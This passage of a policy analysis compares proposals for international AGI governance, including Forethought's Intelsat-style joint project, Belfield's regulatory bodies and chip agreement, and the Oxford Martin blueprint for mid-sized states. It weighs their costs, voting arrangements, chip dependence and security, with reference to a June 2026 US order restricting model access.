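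The plan's author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the eight allies owned half of the chips in equal parts, each could destroy about 6% of the total, so the project would survive one government's mistake. However, destroying the allied half would not stop the United States from running a stolen model on its own half, so this version gives much weaker protection against the danger the switches are meant to prevent.

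### American dominance

Many governments would object to joining a project in which one country has a permanent majority. The proposal concedes that it leaves most of the world's population with little say, but defends this as possibly the best arrangement the United States would accept. Otherwise, the United States would probably develop AGI alone, and its allies would have no vote.

The allies also have more to bargain with than they did in 1964. America could build communications satellites without them, but it depends on Dutch lithography machines and foreign researchers to develop AI. Forethought suggests that the allies form a coalition before they approach Washington and, if necessary, threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or build a rival system. It thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little.

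This is plausible if American leaders believe that AGI is near and want help paying for it, but less so if they expect to get the allies' equipment anyway. The MATCH Act dispute suggests that the United States would try to overrule an ally's export decisions before offering the ally votes in exchange for its cooperation.

The promise of a better deal later is also less reliable than it was in 1964. The draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Europe gained influence over Intelsat partly because its engineers were learning to build their own satellites and rockets. But members of the AI project would by then have agreed not to train rival frontier models, and the project's success might make the United States more powerful. Forethought recognises that a country expecting its lead to grow would be less willing to trade away later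 influence. The allies would be safer if they wrote the future cap on American votes into the first treaty.

### Seizure, secrecy and delay

Forethought's answer to a possible American seizure of the data centres is to combine switches, split weights and chips in allied countries. This would make an open seizure risky, but the United States might instead act through the developer, which would probably be an American company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could make such a company change, within hours, who used its models. A treaty would make a similar order unlawful between the members, but the company would still have to decide whether to disobey its own government. The allies could reduce this risk by placing some of the developer's essential staff and operations in their own countries.

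Secrets are harder to keep among nine governments than within one, and the military value of AGI would make the United States reluctant to share what it knows. In an online reply to a reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Forethought recommended keeping the membership small and requiring strong security from the developers and governments involved. It proposed giving the founders encrypted pieces of the model weights, instead of sharing all technical information as Intelsat did. It also argued that countries in the project would have less reason to develop their own frontier models and perhaps release the weights.

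This is a good reply to the fear of theft. But a government that holds only an encrypted piece of a model learns nothing about it, even though the plan gives that government a vote on when to deploy one. Allied officials would need access to the tests and the developer's evidence. Otherwise, they would vote based on what the Americans chose to tell them.

The plan limits the allies to major decisions to avoid delay. Intelsat took two years to negotiate, which is quick for a treaty, and Forethought credits the small group and the decision to postpone the hardest questions. It also warns that a more even balance of power could slow the talks, because allies with something to withhold can wait for better terms. The features that would make an AI agreement fairer than Intelsat's might therefore also delay it.

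The plan's author has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because they now think companies are more likely to make AI safe in response to customer demand, and AI systems are less likely to improve their successors extremely quickly. The expectation of such rapid improvement was part of the case for putting all frontier development under one organisation. The author still tentatively prefers a joint project to a purely American or UN-led one, but worries that it would concentrate more power than private companies under good regulation would.

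### Buying shares in the developers

A rival proposal, open global investment, would leave development to companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The proposal would need fewer new institutions than a treaty organisation because it resembles the present system. Its supporters hope that widespread ownership would give powerful people everywhere a reason to protect the companies' property rights, and give rival countries a stake in the companies' success.

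In one version, governments would use subsidies and restrictions on competitors to help a single American company lead the field. The company could sell shares carrying different numbers of votes, for example one, ten or a thousand, and reserve those with more votes for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. No country could hold more than perhaps 20%. The United States would keep the power to regulate the company and block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or make foreigners sell their shares. Having data centres in several countries would make that promise harder to break.

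Supporters argue that this would be fairer than an American government project. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If only Americans had stakes in a national project, and all their stakes were equal, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, giving a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. The coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both figures describe extreme inequality. A joint project that reserved equity for other countries would also be less unequal than a purely American one.

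Shares also give their owners a different kind of power from a seat in a treaty organisation. A foreign investor can help elect a company's directors, but the directors must obey the government of the country where the company is based. Emirati funds own part of Anthropic, but their stake gave them no way to stop the order of June 2026. The promises that supporters want from the United States would not have covered that order either, because it neither took the company's property nor taxed it. Foreign governments could still regulate the company's products at home and, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their soil. Under a treaty like the one Forethought proposes, they would also have a legal right to take part in decisions about model release, although they would depend on the United States to respect that right.

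## Two other plans, one led by the United States and one by mid-sized states

The Forethought plan would give America's allies votes, while an earlier proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would have the United States only consult them. Belfield wrote the proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, in September 2024 and published it in July 2025. In November 2025, 29 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed that mid-sized states build frontier models together without either superpower, but neither their proposal nor Belfield's binds any government.

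### Belfield's four bodies

| Body | Job | Precedent | What it could do to an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulators | License large training runs and releases | Regulators of nuclear plants | Refuse permission and cut a company's supply of chips |
| International AI Agency | Set standards, check compliance and spread the benefits of AI | The IAEA | Find that a state does not comply |
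| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep the best AI chips from states that do not comply | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Stop exports |
| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models | The F-35 fighter programme | Withhold its models |

A company would have to notify its national regulator before a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and would eventually need its approval. Regulators could also hold back a finished model until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe.

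In his summary, Belfield says the agency would certify each country's system of regulation. But later he says it would monitor firms and data centres, and contrasts this with a rival proposal for a body that certifies whole countries. Certifying regulators would mean trusting their inspectors, while monitoring projects would require the agency to have its own access to data centres, which governments may be slow to allow. By Belfield's count, states took thirteen years after the IAEA was founded to agree on its standard terms for inspections.

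Under the chip agreement, the penalty for a state out of compliance would be losing the right to buy advanced chips until it complied again. Today's chip controls depend more on who the buyer is than on how well its government regulates AI. The agreement needs few members because few states control the supply of advanced chips, and it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips. A register of the covered chips' owners could begin with reports from six companies. An inspector could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply, which takes longer to arrive from farther away.

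The partnership would include leading companies and democracies allied with the United States, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some EU members. Belfield expects an arrangement similar to the F-35 programme, in which allies' contributions determine how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and when they get their aircraft. He considers unanimity and several kinds of voting, but thinks all of them risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The US government would therefore make the decisions, and the other members could complain or leave.

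Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most participants reasonably content because they could threaten to leave. That threat would weaken over time, because the chips the allies had helped pay for would be in American data centres.

### From the chip order to a hospital

If the partnership wants to train a new model, it orders the next generation of chips before the factories have made them, because other buyers have already taken the current generation. Each chip gets an entry in the register and goes to a site in the United States, where American security agencies vet the staff. The project then gives the American regulator a risk assessment. Testers examine the model during and after training, and the regulator can demand more tests or safeguards before it allows release.

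The American regulator would be judging a project that its own government leads. If the regulator were too lenient, the international agency could object, but the strongest penalty available is refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them. Dutch and Taiwanese officials would have to impose that penalty on a country they rely on for their defence.

Once the model is ready, a Canadian hospital could get access in two ways. The partnership could host the model on its own machines, which would keep the weights in one well-guarded place. It could also send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in Canada, which would adapt the model and sell access to the hospital. The second route could give faster answers and keep the service running if Washington ordered the partnership to cut off foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026.

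But every licensed body would be another place the model could be stolen from, and any of them might retrain it to do something dangerous. Belfield would have the international agency monitor for both, much as the IAEA monitors fuel after an enrichment plant sends it to power stations. He does not choose between the two routes.

For an ally, receiving the weights would be the most valuable part of the plan, because it could not suddenly lose them. The United States would still have considerable power over the ally. Belfield suggests that the partnership could get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and pass the previous generation on to licensed bodies. An ally that quarrelled with the United States could keep its current model but might not get the next one.

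### The Oxford Martin blueprint

The rival plan comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and many partner institutions. Abecassis and colleagues intend it for "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. They do not name these countries. The members would have to close a large gap in computing power. In the data the blueprint uses, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the rest of the G7 had 79,000.

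The economic case depends on the difference between training a model and using it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries save money by splitting that cost, and each can then pay for its own use.

The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the machines for it will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These figures exclude salaries and cover only one run and one cluster, although leading companies may carry out several such projects a year. They may also be too low, since the blueprint estimates that a run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 but cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive of $5 billion to $10 billion.

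Most of the computing power would come from Europe. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI processors, and Abecassis and colleagues counted on five EU-backed "gigafactories" (very large data centres) to supply more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. But the European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, and the first sites should start work around mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

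The partnership would offer high pay and a commitment to responsible development to attract researchers. It would gain less from pooling data, because most training data is already public. Paying experts to label and correct examples is the expensive part, and members could share that cost. Some companies might also license their private data to the project.

The blueprint is much vaguer about who would decide. Federated learning could leave each country in control of its own records, but Abecassis and colleagues do not say who would choose the data for the common model or whether a member could later withdraw consent. They leave the founding members to decide how to release the model, which they could license, host, publish as weights or release through a combination of these. They propose no voting rule or veto, and they do not say who would test the model or vet the staff. They ask only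 that decisions be quick and that governments oversee managers who are free to run the project.

Leaving these questions open makes it easier to gather supporters, but a finance minister could not tell from the blueprint what the country would be buying. The book comparison also implies an answer that the blueprint does not give. If each country runs the model on its own machines, the partners have to hand out copies of the weights and so give up most of their joint control.

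Under an "Airbus for AI" proposal in the Taipei Times (2025), a public-private laboratory would train a family of base models and make them freely available. Members would have no reason to dispute who gets access, but they would be unable to keep a dangerous model from anyone.

### Chips, speed, security and legitimacy

Both plans depend on American chips. Belfield would use that dependence to enforce his rules. Abecassis and colleagues admit in their notes that their plan assumes continued access to hardware sold mostly by American companies. The two plans would also be hard to carry out together. If the US-led partnership had first claim on every new generation of chips, a separate project by mid-sized states would have to train its models on older ones.

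Belfield expects his institutions to take years or even decades to build. He wants the partnership to prove itself with a pilot model before spending more. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to move quickly because the cost of catching up keeps rising. Their partnership would need less diplomacy with Washington but would have to build more, since the United States already has the data centres.

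Belfield's security plan is more developed than the blueprint's. In 2024 he reported that no AI company met the standard for stopping criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone hostile states. His partnership would bring in intelligence agencies, background checks and windowless rooms, which he admits would slow research and put off recruits. The blueprint's partnership would have more places to defend, because it would have a few core sites and perhaps other linked data centres. The blueprint states no rules for defending them, but its members would not have to trust the United States to guard the sites.

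Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. Ranking it first for legitimacy is generous, because the ranking depends on several elected governments taking part, and most of them would have no right to decide anything. The blueprint says the project would distribute power among its members but doesn't explain how. If it did, the project would deserve the ranking.

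### The price of a joint developer

The shutdown of June 2026 made this debate more urgent. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment note that Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the shutdown order. Days after the shutdown, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that it would cost mid-sized states about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier developer of their own.

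| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters and industry on side, such as cheaper electricity | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and power grids | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

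Leicht says his numbers might be off by a lot but should have the right order of magnitude. Some of them do not add up. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers earning $5 million to $8 million a year, but four years of those salaries would come to less than $5 billion. Correcting such errors would not change his main point, because five gigafactories of the size the blueprint expected would supply only about a sixth of the chips he thinks necessary. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said each six months of delay would raise the price by about $100 billion.

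He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and the United States could offer each a better deal to stay out. Members would therefore have to irrevocably commit most of their money and machines in advance. Senior officials from each government would deal with the project, but its managers would run it like a private company.

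The project would also have to stop the United States from blocking its chip supply. Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold things American chip companies need, such as Dutch lithography machines, in the hope that Nvidia would lobby for the project in Washington. But an American ban on chip exports would hurt the project at once, while a ban on lithography machines would mainly reduce how many chips factories could make years later. Withholding South Korean memory would work faster, but South Korea is one of the countries he doubts would join.

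### Cheaper forms of cooperation

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share only what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country controls how it uses the results. The partners would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other places where governments care who controls the system. Each member's access to shared assets would depend on its contributions. Major allocations would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate the group or block its decisions. The proposal comes closer to a decision rule than the Oxford Martin blueprint does, but it does not settle who could release or withdraw a model.

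Brookings opposes using supplies as a threat because this would invite the confrontation that mid-sized states want to avoid. It expects American pressure anyway. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that members of Pax Silica could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter was apparently aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a joint project by allies.

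Even this narrower effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings concedes that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It suggests that governments promise to buy the products, as airlines did for Airbus. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so redirecting a little of that could give companies the confidence to invest.

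*Capability club*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes that the EU first let other mid-sized states use its gigafactories in return for money and access to their machines. Members would also fund research into new methods together. The plan leaves common regulation until later because most of these governments care more about innovation. Delaying regulation might attract more members, but they would have to negotiate over data and model release after they had become dependent on the shared machines.

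### Bargaining for access instead

Other writers would rather have mid-sized states import the best models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these states can compete in putting frontier AI to use across their governments and economies. Leicht adds in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its attackers will struggle to defend itself. He told Reed that the best near-term strategy is to become a useful part of the American supply chain and to trade computing power for access to models.

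*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, also says that aligning with a superpower can be a choice rather than a surrender. It gives the UAE as an example of a country that aligned from a position of strength. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Liu considers full independence unattainable and prefers small groups of states with complementary strengths.

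Supporters of a joint developer and supporters of bargaining want to use the same leverage. If Europe threatens to withhold lithography machines to get chips for its own developer, it can't easily use the same threat to secure access to American models. Leicht acknowledges this drawback and calls the project an all-in bet.

For Winter-Levy and colleagues, the choice depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and motive to restrict access, so the supply-chain chokepoints they recommend matter most, though they think chokepoints are useful in almost every scenario. If cheap models stay close to the best, guaranteed access and owning a frontier developer both matter less.

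The events of June 2026 are a warning about the terms of any bargain, because Anthropic's offer to the fifteen countries did not bind the US government. An agreement with Washington would be worth more than one with a company, but Leicht doubts that economic interest can restrain such a volatile administration. He also expects no government to fund the alternative. Of these writers, he comes closest to believing that neither course will work, and he recommends bargaining as the better hedge.

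He is too quick to dismiss a cheaper model that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that such a model is useless if the United States cuts off access to frontier models and unnecessary if it does not. But the June cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and a model like this would have given allied governments a fallback. Having one would also let them negotiate without fearing a total loss of service. It would not protect them from a rival with much stronger AI, the danger that concerns him most.

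### What governments have funded

No group of mid-sized states had publicly funded a joint frontier developer by early December 2026. The money has gone to national projects and European data centres. The EU tender is for up to seven gigafactories. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the EU hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. In early 2025, the EU had spoken of €20 billion for the gigafactories.

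Japan's Noetra project aims to build models for robots and industry. A government agency selected it, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so it will still depend on American hardware. It expects its first major model around the 2028 financial year and one for robotics around 2030.

South Korea supports several competing groups of domestic companies. According to its science ministry, four Korean models from the first half of 2026 are on Epoch AI's list of notable models, though Brookings judges that they do not yet match the best American and Chinese systems. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to attract investors and 30 leading researchers. Of these efforts, it is the closest to joint development, but it looks for new methods and its budget is far smaller than the one Leicht describes.

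Private donors are also funding research on the subject. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million in grants, enough to fund studies but not an AI developer.

### Computing power and better algorithms

Belfield's plan assumes that AI will keep improving largely because developers use more computing power. He says the institutions he proposes would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to train models well across scattered data centres.

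The evidence from 2026 weakens the assumption but does not overturn it. Brookings describes near-frontier Chinese models whose weights anyone can get at very low cost, even though China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Having chips has also not guaranteed success. Leicht observes that xAI was renting its computing power to Anthropic and that Meta was struggling despite its resources.

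He warns, however, that the low prices quoted for some Chinese models cover only the final training run. They exclude earlier experiments, later training and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work, all of which need chips. Followers can also train on the answers of leading models, so their success depends partly on others' computing power. More than half of his $500 billion estimate is for chips and data centres.

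Better algorithms weaken Belfield's threshold for regulation the most. If, for example, they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need a quarter of that in 2028, and a company could train it without notifying anyone. Belfield would still have regulators test smaller models before release, but they might not know about a model that an army or a company kept for itself. He expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. To keep catching the same dangerous abilities, regulators would instead have to lower it and inspect many more developers.

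The chip agreement would hold up better, because developers with more chips can test more new ideas and make more use of those that work. It could help its members stay ahead, but a state without the best chips could still reach a dangerous level of ability a few years later. The agreement would therefore delay the spread of that ability rather than prevent it.

Abecassis and colleagues see an opportunity for mid-sized states to bet on new methods instead of matching American spending. Leicht replies that a laboratory with more chips would probably find those methods first. Brookings points out that cheaper training also weakens the commercial case for the blueprint, because governments can adapt a free Chinese model instead of paying for another general-purpose one. They would have to justify a model of their own by the control it gave them, and the blueprint does not yet explain how they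 would share that control.
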